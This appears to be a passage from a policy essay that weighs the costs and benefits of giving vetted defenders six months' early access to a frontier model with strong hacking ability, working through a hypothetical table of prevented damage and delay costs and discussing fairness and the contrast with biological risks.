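Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many repairs take effect before attackers have an equally good model. In a hypothetical example, there are 1,000 flaws and the vetted organisations repair 100 a month. Each repair that users install in time prevents $1 million of damage. Excluding everyone else costs $50 million a month, in lost work and in attacks that small defenders could have stopped.

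net benefit = (repairs installed in time × $1 million) − (months held back × $50 million)

| Attackers get an equal model after | Repairs that users install | Damage prevented | Cost of six months' delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | All | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| 3 months | All | $300 million | $300 million | 0 |
| 6 months | Half | $300 million | $300 million | 0 |
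| 3 months | Half | $150 million | $300 million | −$150 million |

If attackers catch up after three months, the rest of the delay only keeps the model from honest users. Releasing it then would halve the cost of the delay and, if users had installed every repair, leave a net benefit of $150 million. A developer should therefore treat six months as the maximum delay and keep checking what attackers can already get.

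Casper says that open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones. He expects an open-weight model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If those six months run from the day the closed model was ready, the vetted defenders get their full head start, and the closed model's public release comes at about the same time as the open equivalent. The head start is shorter if rivals had already made progress in secret. It could be longer if rivals learn by training on the closed model's answers, since they can't begin until they have access to that model.

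The number of installed repairs is easier to influence. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a clinic that never installs it may be in more danger than before. In the six-month case, getting users to install all the repairs instead of half is worth another $300 million. A government could spend much of that sum on helping small organisations update their systems, and the benefit would still exceed the cost.

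The totals don't show how the benefits and burdens are distributed. Vetted companies and their customers receive most of the protection, while people outside the programme bear most of the burden. Admitting suppliers that serve small organisations would spread the benefit. Publishing the admission rules, setting an end date and letting an outside evaluator inspect how the developer uses the model would make it harder to turn a security measure into a lasting privilege.

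This approach suits software because one company can repair a flaw for millions of users in a few days. It is less suited to a model that could help people make biological weapons, because vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation take much longer to provide. After six months, defenders might be hardly any safer than when the delay began.
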